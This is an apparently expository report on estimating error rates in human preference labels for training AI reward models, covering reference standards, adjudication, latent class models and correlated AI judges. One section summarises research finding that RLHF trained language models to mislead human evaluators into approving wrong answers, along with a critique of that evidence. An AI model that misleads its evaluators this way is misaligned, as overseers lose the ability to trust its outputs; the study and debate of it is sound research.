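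Some researchers add a surrogate biomarker, a substance in the body that rises with intake but also depends on other things, such as how well a person absorbs it. Vitamin C in the blood is a surrogate biomarker for fruit and vegetable intake. Rosner, Michels and colleagues (2008), in *Measurement error correction for nutritional exposures with correlated measurement error*, used it with questionnaires and seven-day food records from 323 people, measured twice, four years apart. Their model allows the personal biases in the two self-reports to be correlated, but assumes these biases are unrelated to whatever else affects vitamin C in the blood.

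Keogh and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter using data on fruit and vegetable intake from a study of more than 25,000 people in Norfolk, England. They varied parameters that researchers usually fix and found that, depending on the values, errors in the self-reports could greatly weaken an association between diet and disease or slightly strengthen it. They warn that common assumptions could lead to a large overcorrection, the opposite of the mistake in the OPEN comparison. Thousands of participants did not narrow this range, for the same reason that more audits don't narrow the range for e.

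Their approach is easy to apply to preference audits. A developer who can't estimate b can report the noise rate for several plausible values, as in the table at the start of this section, instead of a single figure calculated by assuming b = e × r.

### Errors in the earnings records

The validations of earnings reports described earlier treated payroll and tax records as the truth. When economists later relaxed this assumption, the finding of mean reversion weakened the most.

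Bound and Krueger's estimates for men in 1977 (a variance of 0.529 for recorded earnings and 0.116 for the errors, with a covariance of −0.104) are also consistent with no mean reversion. The same figures would result if true earnings had a variance of 0.425, the records added random errors with a variance of 0.104, and the survey answers added random errors with a variance of 0.012. The covariance would be negative because a record that is too high by chance makes an accurate answer look too low.

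In that version, survey answers have a reliability ratio of 0.97 and payroll records have a ratio of 0.80. It is hard to believe that men remembered their pay better than employers recorded it, but the truth could lie between the two versions. The slope that predicts true earnings from survey answers is 0.97 in both, as the alloyed gold standard result implies, but the share of the error that comes from the workers' answers differs.

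Linking a survey answer to the wrong person's record has a similar effect. If that record belongs to a high earner, an honest answer will usually look like under-reporting. If 5% of links are wrong and there are no other errors, each extra 1% of recorded earnings will appear to lower the reporting error by 0.05%. Bound and Krueger found a fall of about 0.2%, so wrong links would have to be very common to explain all of it.

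Kapteyn and Ypma (2007), in *Measurement Error and Misclassification*, allowed for wrong links in Swedish data on the 2002 earnings of people aged 50 and over, and most of the apparent mean reversion in survey answers disappeared. But to fit the model, they had to assume that a certain fraction of people had error-free earnings. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, varied that fraction with British data and found that some of the model's estimates changed.

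Jenkins and Rios-Avila built a more general model in *Reconciling Reports* (2021). It allows for wrong links, mean-reverting errors in both sources, and the possibility that the survey and the record cover different periods. They found that survey earnings, scaled up to a full year, were too low on average, but the errors showed no mean reversion. The data covered British workers in 2011–12, so the result doesn't prove that the American findings were wrong, but it makes mean reversion a less safe assumption for correcting other surveys.

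Abowd and Stinson (2013), in *Estimating Measurement Error in Annual Job Earnings*, took the argument further and gave neither source priority. They compared a US Census Bureau survey with administrative records and defined true earnings as a weighted average of the two. Suppose a worker reports $40,000 and the record shows $44,000. If the record gets all the weight, the worker is wrong by $4,000. If each source gets half, true earnings are $42,000 and both are wrong by $2,000. Using equal weights for everyone would cut the estimated variance of the survey errors to a quarter of the traditional validation estimate from the same data. Abowd and Stinson point out that researchers must choose the weights in advance unless an audit has established true earnings.

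The finding that errors persist held up better. *Estimating Measurement Error in SIPP Annual Job Earnings*, which also compares that survey with administrative records, attributes 18% of the variation in reported earnings to error. That implies a reliability ratio of 0.82, the same as Bound and Krueger's figure for men. The ratio for year-to-year changes was 0.62, close to their 0.65. But the errors in the records persisted too. If an employer's payroll system left out the same payment every year, a comparison with the survey would make the worker seem to repeat the same mistake. Errors in the payroll records may therefore explain some of the 0.40 correlation that Bound and Krueger found between men's errors in consecutive years.

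## What a human preference can be checked against

Preferences have no equivalent of the biomarkers that nutrition researchers could use to check some self-reports. A developer can compare a preference label with an answer key, an expert's verdict, the majority's choice or the same annotator's later judgement. A label can be right by one of these references and wrong by another.

Suppose a user asks which of two phone contracts is cheaper over two years. The first response sets out the costs in a clear table but adds them up wrongly and recommends the more expensive contract. The annotator prefers it to the second response, which reaches the right answer in a dense paragraph.

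| Reference | A label is wrong if | The label in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | the chosen response is incorrect and the other is correct | Wrong |
| Expert adjudication | an expert applying the guidelines would choose the other response | Depends on how the guidelines weigh accuracy against clarity |
| Population majority | most people in a stated population would choose the other response | Right, if most users like the table |
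| The same person later | the annotator would choose the other response on reflection | Wrong, if she would switch after adding up the costs herself |

### Answer keys

An answer key can expose errors that both the annotator and a human auditor would make. For example, a persuasive explanation could mislead them both, but it doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used answer keys to measure how often people approve wrong answers and to test whether RLHF makes this more common.

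In one task, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, and they could read the passage. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. For 250 random questions per task, they judged answers from the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written each answer.

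One version of the reading model was trained with rewards learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with rewards learned from Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF | All judgements wrong, before | All judgements wrong, after |
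|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The rates for wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the increase. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In the first reading experiment, evaluators were wrong more often than chance.

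A human auditor would have missed many of these mistakes. In the programming task, two evaluators' judgements of the same program correlated at 0.63, but an evaluator's judgement correlated with the answer key at only 0.49. If evaluators' errors were independent given the correct answer, the correlation between two evaluators would be about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The observed 0.63 suggests that they often made the same mistakes, perhaps because they tried the same kinds of simple test.

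In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of the increase may come from major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. But if the bugs affected only the training, the evaluators still approved 65% of one set of wrong answers and 41% of another on the same questions. Error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's, as Fiedler found with AI judges.

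*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls. After RLHF, the share of responses receiving the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also became more common. These figures do not measure how often evaluators approve a wrong answer.

The answer keys in Wen and colleagues' experiments also came from people. Three to five readers with no time limit settled the right answer to each reading question, and people wrote the programming tests, about 34 per problem. A program could pass every test and still contain a bug. The keys were more trustworthy than the evaluators' judgments because the people who made the keys had more time, which also makes the keys a form of expert adjudication.

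For preference data, a bigger limitation is that correctness is only part of what people want. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score the overall quality of AI responses and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Six of the ten helped predict the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's request had much less effect.

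Suppose the developer with 50,000 comparisons has an answer key showing that exactly one response is correct in 10,000 of them, and annotators chose the incorrect response in 3,000 of those. If the guidelines put accuracy first, the 10,000 labels have a 30% error rate. If the target is what users prefer, some of the 3,000 choices may not be errors, because annotators may have knowingly chosen a clearer answer with a small mistake. The key cannot be used to check the other 40,000 labels, because both responses are correct, both are incorrect, or the question has no correct answer.

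### Expert verdicts

An expert can weigh accuracy against clarity and judge pairs that have no answer key. An expert's verdict is most useful when ordinary annotators overlook something the expert checks.

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes people overlook errors. They instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, hid these instructions from the crowdworkers, and asked them to mark factual errors. They then checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out responses that refused the request:

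| Style of response | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most about 57% of the errors in cautious responses and 9% in authoritative ones. They had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they either skipped many checks or trusted what they read.

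The researchers' percentages correspond to 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so chance could explain the difference between the two rates. Chance is a less likely explanation for the growth in the gap between researchers and crowdworkers, which is 17 points wider for authoritative responses than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of roughly 15. The researchers were also testing the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

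Splitting a preference into criteria doesn't guarantee that people judge each one independently. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a model's response to a different request. The mismatch made the response irrelevant but should not have affected whether its facts were true. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses. They may have formed a poor first impression and assumed the response had other faults.

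The expert's procedure can also change what their judgment measures. When people checked a response for a list of errors before scoring it, their overall scores depended more on those errors than did the scores of people who had not seen the list. An auditor with a checklist may therefore disagree with an annotator who chose the response they preferred, even if both judged carefully. If the developer wants to know what users would choose, the auditor's verdict may be a worse measure than the annotator's.

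Experts also disagree with each other. Suppose two experts agree on 75% of pairs, and each differs from the final adjudication independently and at the same rate e. By the formula used earlier for repeated interviews, 2e(1 − e) = 0.25, so each expert differs from the adjudication on about 15% of pairs. If one of these experts audited an annotator whose labels always matched the adjudication, the annotator would appear to be wrong about 15% of the time.

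### What most people prefer

For a model with many users, the target could be the response that most of them would choose. The developer has to state which people count, because programmers and beginners may prefer different explanations of the same bug. Most hired annotators may also prefer a different response than most users would.

When labels are checked against the majority preference, a vote against the majority need not be a mistake. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A and 40% prefer B. If each annotator is a randomly chosen user who reports their preference perfectly, 40% of the labels will favour B, and the audit would count all of them as errors.

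Now suppose that annotators pick the response they do not prefer 10% of the time. The share of votes for B becomes:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

The labels disagree with the majority 42% of the time, but only 10% of them misrecord the annotator's preference. Training annotators to be more careful could remove those errors, but 40% of users would still prefer B.

Treating the minority's votes as noise can damage the reward model. If 60% of votes favor response A over response B, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's reward 0.41 points above B's. If the developer changed every vote for B into a vote for A, all the votes would favor A, and training would keep widening the gap without limit.

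A small panel is also an unreliable guide to the majority. If 60% of all users prefer A, a majority of five randomly chosen users will still prefer B 32% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake. With 101 users, this falls to about 2%. When the population is almost evenly split, reporting the share who prefer each response is more informative than naming a winner.

Votes could split 60 to 40 between A and B because people have different preferences, or because everyone prefers A but chooses B at random 40% of the time. Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases. People with stable preferences would repeat their choices every time, while people making random mistakes at this rate would repeat them only 52% of the time.

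### The same person, asked again

An annotator's later judgement can therefore serve as a reference for their personal preference. If annotators had stable preferences and made random errors at the 10% rate above, they would change 18% of their choices, as in the earlier reinterview example, regardless of how preferences were split across the population.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent judgements in two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM they scored AI responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful prompts were. Software identified pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and two scores that differed by at least 15 points counted as a conflict. The median annotator had conflicts on 56.4% of these pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few unreliable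 people.

The PRISM figure probably exaggerates how often people contradict themselves, because similar prompts can have different responses. Someone who scores a good answer 90 and a poor answer to the same question 50 is not being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 136 conflicts more closely and found that the prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the responses were identical in only 65.

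The paper also gives two different counts for PRISM at the same similarity threshold: 136 conflicts in 683 pairs (20%) and 24,138 in 43,933 (55%). The median of 56.4% seems to belong with the larger count. In the larger analysis, 54.8% of pairs with a prompt similarity of 1 conflicted, compared with 51% of pairs with a similarity of 0.6 to 0.7 (calculated from the published totals). If the conflicts came mainly from people changing their minds about the same thing, they should become rarer as the prompts become more alike.

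Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 15-point threshold partly because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's scores. But in a bell-shaped distribution, 32% of differences lie more than one standard deviation from the average, whether the scores are precise or erratic, so it is unsurprising that about a third of pairs conflict. It matters more whether 15 points is a large difference for the purpose at hand.

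In PluriHarms, people rated the prompts themselves, so differences between responses can't explain the conflicts. But the 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs differed in substance. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps about students. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in 106 of the 240 conflicts the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

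The other three pairs are better evidence because the researchers judged the prompts in each pair equivalent. Scores differed by more than 15 points in about 29% of these comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. Some of the difference may still be meaningful. Two prompts about manipulating a nuclear reactor received average scores of 79.6 and 64.7. Random errors alone should have produced similar averages, so many annotators probably reacted to the wording in the same way.

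PRISM also contains 44 conflicts in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical. The two scores differed by 35 points on average, and one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without having an opinion. These cases show that people can be very inconsistent, but not how often they are, because the researchers selected cases with conflicting scores.

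An annotator's scores can change without changing which response they prefer. If someone scores two responses 80 and 60 on Monday and 60 and 40 on Tuesday, both scores drop by 20 points, but they still prefer the first response. To estimate the error rate of preference labels, the developer should have the annotator repeat the comparison rather than the scoring, ideally after enough time to forget the first choice.

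People can repeat their mistakes, so consistent answers can still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so repeating the comparison won't reveal that they understood the question differently.

An annotator's later judgement is a better reference if it is also more considered, for example because she had more time, looked up the facts or wrote down her reasons before choosing. If she repeats the task at the end of a long shift, her first answer may be better. She may also have changed her mind, in which case both labels correctly recorded what she preferred when she gave them.

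### Disagreement as noise or as information

Much research on label noise assumes that each item has one true label and treats disagreement as error. This assumption makes sense when the label records whether a program works, and it gives the developer a single training target. If annotators' mistakes are independent, combining several labels also brings the result closer to the true label.

Other researchers treat disagreement as information about how people differ. When people judge whether a remark is offensive, their experiences and values can lead them to different but defensible answers. Reducing these answers to a majority label discards the minority's view, so these researchers recommend keeping the full distribution of answers or modelling each annotator separately.

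Ghafouri and colleagues object that both approaches can assume too much. Preserving every answer is not useful if some people had no opinion and picked a number to finish the task. More elaborate noise models could give each annotator and item its own error rate, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers need to respond differently to a missing opinion, a misunderstood question and a genuine difference in values.

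Chew and colleagues propose a test of whether a task has one shared truth or individual truths. They apply it to VariErr, the dataset described earlier, in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label in writing. Two months later, the annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them, and decided which ones made sense.

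The test models the log-odds that a judge approves a label as the sum of an overall level and four effects:

log-odds of approval = overall level + annotator + judge + item + annotator–judge pair

The item effect is large if some items confuse everyone. The annotator effect is large if judges widely reject some people's labels. The judge effect is large if some people approve more labels than others. The pair effect captures people who are especially likely to accept, or reject, one another's reasoning.

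According to Chew and colleagues, one shared truth is the better description if items vary much more than the other three effects. Individual truths are the better description if annotators and pairs vary much more than items. The results on VariErr were:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Annotator–judge pair | 0.23 | 10% |
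| Annotator | 0.02 | 1% |

Neither pattern appears. Items vary about four times as much as pairs, which counts against individual truths, but judges vary even more than items. Chew and colleagues interpret the judge and pair effects as favouring individual truths, but the judge effect is weak support because it may only reflect strictness. A judge one standard deviation stricter than average would approve a typical label about 76% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would approve it about 97% of the time. These judges could agree on which explanations are better and still differ in which ones they accept.

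The pair effect may be partly due to people approving their own work. Four annotators and four judges make 16 pairs, and in four of these the annotator is also the judge. People probably find their own reasoning convincing even when they don't recognise it, which would create a pair effect even if no two people shared an interpretation. Chew and colleagues also acknowledge that pairs could agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples.

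The stronger evidence comes from comparing two definitions of error. A typical annotator departed from the consensus on about 18% of typical items, but rejected their own earlier label and explanation on only about 7%. For ambiguous items, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high, while the odds of self-rejection were about a third lower. Annotators therefore tended to stand by their labels on the items where others disagreed with them.

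Individual truths would produce this pattern, but the evidence is limited. Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns, so part of the ninefold increase follows from how they defined ambiguity. People may also stand by a mistaken explanation because they make the same mistake again. With only four annotators, one who was unusually self-critical could account for much of the variation in self-rejection.

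A developer could run a similar test on preference data if annotators write reasons for their choices, as they did for HelpSteer3-Preference. The test would need many more than four people, and the analysis should separate annotators' judgements of their own labels from their judgements of other people's. It should also separate different kinds of question, because annotators may share one standard for whether code works but have several for whether a reply is kind.

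## Recovering error rates when every judge is human

Most preference pairs have no answer key, so a developer can only compare people's judgements with one another. Those comparisons can still yield error rates, but only if the developer assumes something about the judges that the comparisons can't confirm. The main strategies differ in what they assume:

| Strategy | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Declare an adjudication procedure to be the target | The adjudicated label is right by definition |
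| Correct for the auditor's error rates | Those rates are known, and the auditor's errors are independent of the annotators' |
| Infer everyone's error rates from patterns of agreement | All the judges' errors are independent of one another |

Independence here is conditional on the true answer. Once we know which response is better, learning that one judge got the pair wrong doesn't change the probability that another did.

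### Declaring an adjudication to be the target

Chew and Williams developed their method, partially adjudicated design-based supervised learning, for projects that can't afford to adjudicate every audited item. All items have an automated score, two people label each item in a random audit sample, and some of the audited items also receive an adjudicated label.

In the running example, the recorded label could serve as the score. Two auditors might judge 4,000 of the 50,000 pairs, and an expert panel might adjudicate 1,000 of those. Each pair then has an 8% chance of an audit (π = 0.08), and each audited pair has a 25% chance of adjudication (ρ = 0.25).

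The pseudo-outcome described earlier corrects a prediction once. Chew and Williams nest a second correction inside the first:

g + (R/π)(μ − g) + (RV/πρ)(A − μ)

- g predicts the adjudicated label from what is known about every pair.
- μ is a better prediction that also uses the two auditors' labels. R is 1 for audited pairs and 0 for the rest, so the second term moves from g to μ wherever the auditors' labels exist.
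- A is the adjudicated label, and V is 1 for adjudicated pairs. The third term corrects whatever μ still gets wrong.

For one pair labelled "first preferred", g is 0.78. Both auditors would choose the second response, which would lower the prediction to μ = 0.30. The panel would also choose the second response, so A is 0. The pair contributes 0.78 if nobody audits it, −5.22 if the auditors judge it but the panel does not, and −20.22 if both do. These outcomes have probabilities of 92%, 6% and 2%, so the expected contribution is 0, which equals the panel's verdict.

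The same cancellation happens for any g and μ. The auditors can be biased and share each other's mistakes without biasing the result, because their labels are used only to help predict the panel's verdict. Using these labels makes the estimate more precise. A method that ignored the auditors would multiply the whole gap between A and g by 50, while the nested version uses a multiplier of only 12.5 for the part of the gap that the auditors' labels explain.

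Chew and Williams simulated datasets of 50,000 items, some of which were hard for everyone, and estimated a regression coefficient with a true value of 1. Methods that treated the automated scores, one person's labels or the majority of two people's labels as the truth had biases ranging from −0.41 in the easiest scenario to −0.85 in the hardest, and their 95% intervals never contained the true value. Majority voting failed because both people tended to err on the same hard items.

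The two methods that relied on adjudicated labels were nearly unbiased, and their intervals contained the true value 94% to 96% of the time. Using only the adjudicated labels gave a typical error 1.21 times that of the nested method in the easiest scenario and 1.11 times in a more realistic one. In the hardest scenario the ratio was 1.01, because the human labels were too noisy to predict the adjudicated ones.

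They also tested the method on about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowdworkers had rated as personal attacks or not. Nobody knows which comments truly are attacks, so Chew and Williams constructed a truth from one panel of workers and drew the audit labels from others. They then estimated how being logged in relates to making an attack. Their results for three versions of the truth imply the following:

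| Constructed truth | True coefficient | Estimate from one worker's labels | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of the panel's votes | −1.42 | −1.09 | 0% |
| Majority of the panel | −1.50 | −1.09 | 0% |
| Share of the panel calling it an attack | −1.10 | −1.09 | 98% |

The uncorrected estimate is the same in every row. It is badly biased if each comment has a single right answer that the panel's votes reveal, but almost exactly right if the target is the share of people who see an attack. The nested method had little bias in all three cases, though it estimated a different quantity in each.

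The method also reproduces any bias in the adjudication. In another simulation, the adjudicator gave the wrong label to 7.5% of items with a high value of the main predictor and 2.5% of the others. These errors, which averaged 5%, biased the nested estimate by −0.13, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time. More data would lower this coverage, since the intervals would narrow around the wrong value. With four times as many items at every stage, they would contain the true value less than half the time.

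A preference panel that favours longer responses would have the same effect if the target is accuracy or what users prefer.

### Correcting for the auditor's error rates

A developer who knows how often the auditor errs can correct for those errors by using the inversion formula again, this time on the auditor. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives this correction for people who mark AI models' answers as right or wrong.

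Suppose she chooses the first response in 92% of the pairs where it is better and 12% of those where it is worse, so she errs on about 10% of pairs. If her verdicts favour the first response 52% of the time, the true share is:

(0.52 − 0.12) / (0.92 − 0.12) = 0.50

Her errors also distort the annotators' confusion matrix. If the developer took her verdicts as the truth, the annotators' rates would appear to be s = 0.77 and f = 0.29, instead of 0.84 and 0.24. To recover the true rates, the developer writes down how each combination of label and verdict arises:

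- labelled "first", auditor chose first: 0.92 × ps + 0.12 × (1 − p)f
- labelled "first", auditor chose second: 0.08 × ps + 0.88 × (1 − p)f

About 40.1% of audited pairs would fall in the first category and 13.9% in the second. Solving the two equations gives ps = 0.42 and (1 − p)f = 0.12, and dividing both by 0.5 gives the correct s and f.

These equations require independent errors. If half of the auditor's mistakes fell on pairs that the annotators also got wrong, the two shares would be 43% and 11%. The correction would then give s = 0.91 and f = 0.17, for a noise rate of 13% instead of the true 20%. The raw disagreement rate happens to equal the true rate in this case, as shown earlier, so the correction makes the estimate worse.

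Someone also has to supply the 92% and the 12%. Choi and colleagues suggest estimating them from a set of adjudicated examples, but the adjudicators may err too, and correcting for their errors would take another reference. Adjudication is still worth doing when the adjudicators are more reliable than the auditor, for instance because they can run the code or spend a day checking sources. If they have the auditor's training and share her tastes, they will approve many of her mistakes, and her measured error rate will be too low.

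The auditor's error rates, like the annotators', may not carry over from one kind of question to another, such as from judging code that has an answer key to judging whether a reply is tactful.

Estimating the auditor's rates adds uncertainty that further auditing can't remove. With 50 adjudicated pairs of each kind, uncertainty in those rates would leave a margin of about 7 points on p, even if she judged all 50,000 pairs. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that if an auditor's reliability is unknown, one fallible verdict per item generally can't determine the true share without further assumptions. Their experiments use multiple-choice questions with answer keys, so they don't test the correction for human error.

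### Inferring errors from agreement

The most ambitious strategy does without a trusted judge. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, presented a way to estimate each observer's error rates in patient records when the true answer is unavailable. For preference labels it would work as follows:

1. Guess the better response in each pair, for example from the majority vote.
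2. Estimate each judge's s and f as if the guesses were right.
3. Recalculate the probability that each response is better, giving more weight to the more reliable judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Agreement is informative because accurate judges agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. If errors are independent, the correlation between two judges' verdicts is the product of each judge's correlation with the truth. With three judges, the first one's correlation with the truth, a₁, therefore follows from the three correlations between judges:

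a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose two annotators each err on 20% of pairs and an expert errs on 10%. If each response is better half the time and errors are equally likely in both directions, a judge with error rate e has a correlation of 1 − 2e with the truth. That is 0.6 for each annotator and 0.8 for the expert. The annotators' verdicts then correlate at 0.36 with each other and at 0.48 with the expert's. The formula gives a₁² = 0.36 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.36, so a₁ is 0.6 and the first annotator's error rate is 20%, which matches the assumed rate.

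Without those simplifying assumptions, the developer can check by counting whether the data contain enough information. Three judges choosing between two responses can produce eight patterns of votes. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so seven of them are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns, namely p and each judge's s and f.

| Judges | Populations | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
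|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The last row describes a design from Hui and Walter's *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980), which applies two tests to people from two populations with different disease prevalence. The tests' error rates are the same in both populations, so each population supplies three frequencies but adds only one unknown, its prevalence. A developer could do the same with two batches of comparisons, one in which a stronger model's response always comes first and one in which the order is random.

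*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions behind this design. Prevalence must differ between the populations, the tests must perform equally well in both, and their errors must be independent given true disease status. Equal performance is doubtful for preference labels, because changing the model can change how hard the pairs are to judge. The judges must also be better than chance, because the same votes could come from judges who are usually wrong.

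### How shared errors escape the model

With three judges, the seven frequencies are just enough to estimate seven unknowns, so adding one more rules out a unique answer. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, describe this problem in veterinary testing, where adding a term for dependence between tests leaves too little information for a unique estimate.

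Suppose three annotators judge every pair. They all agree on 73% of pairs, and each of them is the odd one out on 9%. The extra unknown is the share of pairs in which one response is false but so confident that all three choose it. Every row of this table fits the votes exactly:

| Pairs that mislead all three | Error rate on the other pairs | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
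| 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 20% | 13% | 30% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% |

A model that assumes annotators err independently always sets the share of pairs that mislead everyone to 0%. It gives an estimated accuracy of 90% for each annotator and 99.9% for unanimous labels. If 20% of pairs actually mislead everyone, the true accuracies are 70% and 72%.

Hiring more annotators may not help. Suppose the worse response is more persuasive in a fifth of pairs, and each annotator has a 90% chance of choosing it. In the other pairs, each has a 90% chance of choosing the better response. About nine in ten votes agree in both kinds of pair, so the model will estimate 90% accuracy when the true figure is 74%, whether there are three annotators or thirty.

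Errors that only some of the judges share can make the best judge look like the worst. If the two annotators in the earlier example share half their errors, the correlation between their verdicts rises from 0.36 to 0.60, but each annotator's correlation with the expert stays at 0.48. The model then estimates error rates of 11% for the annotators and 19% for the expert, although the true rates are still 20% and 10%. This happens because the model attributes the annotators' extra agreement to accuracy, and so attributes too many of their disagreements with the expert to the expert's errors.

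*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports simulations in which wrongly assuming independence led to biased estimates and unreliable intervals, but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. Which approach is better depends on how much error the judges share. In the example with three annotators, any two disagree on 18% of pairs, so treating one as the gold standard gives another an error rate of 18%. If every annotator mislabels the same 10% of pairs, the true rate is 20%, and the 10% estimate from the model that assumes independence is much further off.

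### What helps

A few pairs with answer keys can expose errors that all the judges share. If annotators chose the wrong response in 30 of 100 such pairs, the exact 95% confidence interval for their error rate would run from 21% to 40%, which excludes the model's estimate of 10%. Like hidden test questions, the keyed pairs must resemble the other pairs in the dataset.

Different kinds of judge also help, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. One might run the code, another might look up the facts, and a third might read both responses rewritten in the same neutral style. With four judges there are 15 independent frequencies and nine unknowns, so the developer can also model errors that some of the judges share. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests are dependent, based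 on how they work. Two annotators trained by the same vendor would be an obvious pair to treat as dependent.

Many models of crowdsourced labels account for factors such as annotators' expertise and the difficulty of items but typically still assume that votes are otherwise independent, according to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). That paper instead models the dependence between AI judges directly.

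Using a separate random order for each judge prevents the shared order effects described earlier, but it doesn't prevent errors caused by a persuasive falsehood in the pair itself.

The developer can report a range to account for any shared error that remains, as with the earlier bounds. If the keyed pairs suggest that 10% to 20% of pairs mislead every judge, the table above gives a noise rate of 20% to 30%.

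### AI judges as a further reference

An AI judge is a cheap additional judge that might make different mistakes from people. Developers often use several and count their votes. Two studies from 2026 measured how many independent judges such a panel is worth, using the design effect:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

Here n is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested AI judges on preference pairs. Their main panel was five small open-weight models, each with two prompts.

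| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open-weight judges | 0.19 | 3.8 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if errors were independent. The majority vote was right on 72% of items, 22 points below the prediction for independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap across the datasets tested, even with access to the correct answers.

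Kohli's corresponding effective numbers for human annotators are higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets. But the study treated the majority verdict of 100 people as the truth, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. This makes human errors look more independent than they are.

In the panels Hossain and colleagues tested, mixing judges of different ability reduced shared errors more than mixing companies did. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, while the correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07. But a panel with a higher effective number of judges can still be less accurate. On the same 400 pairs, the majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven.

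The frontier judges' high correlation could also come from errors in the reference labels. Suppose three judges each err on 3% of pairs, independently of one another, but the reference labels are wrong on 5%. All three judges will usually disagree with the reference on those mislabeled pairs and seem to share an error. Each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and any two would appear to have an error correlation of 0.59 and to err together about eight times as often as independence predicts. Hossain and colleagues report accuracies of 91% to 93%, a correlation of 0.56 and joint errors at 7.7 times the independent rate.

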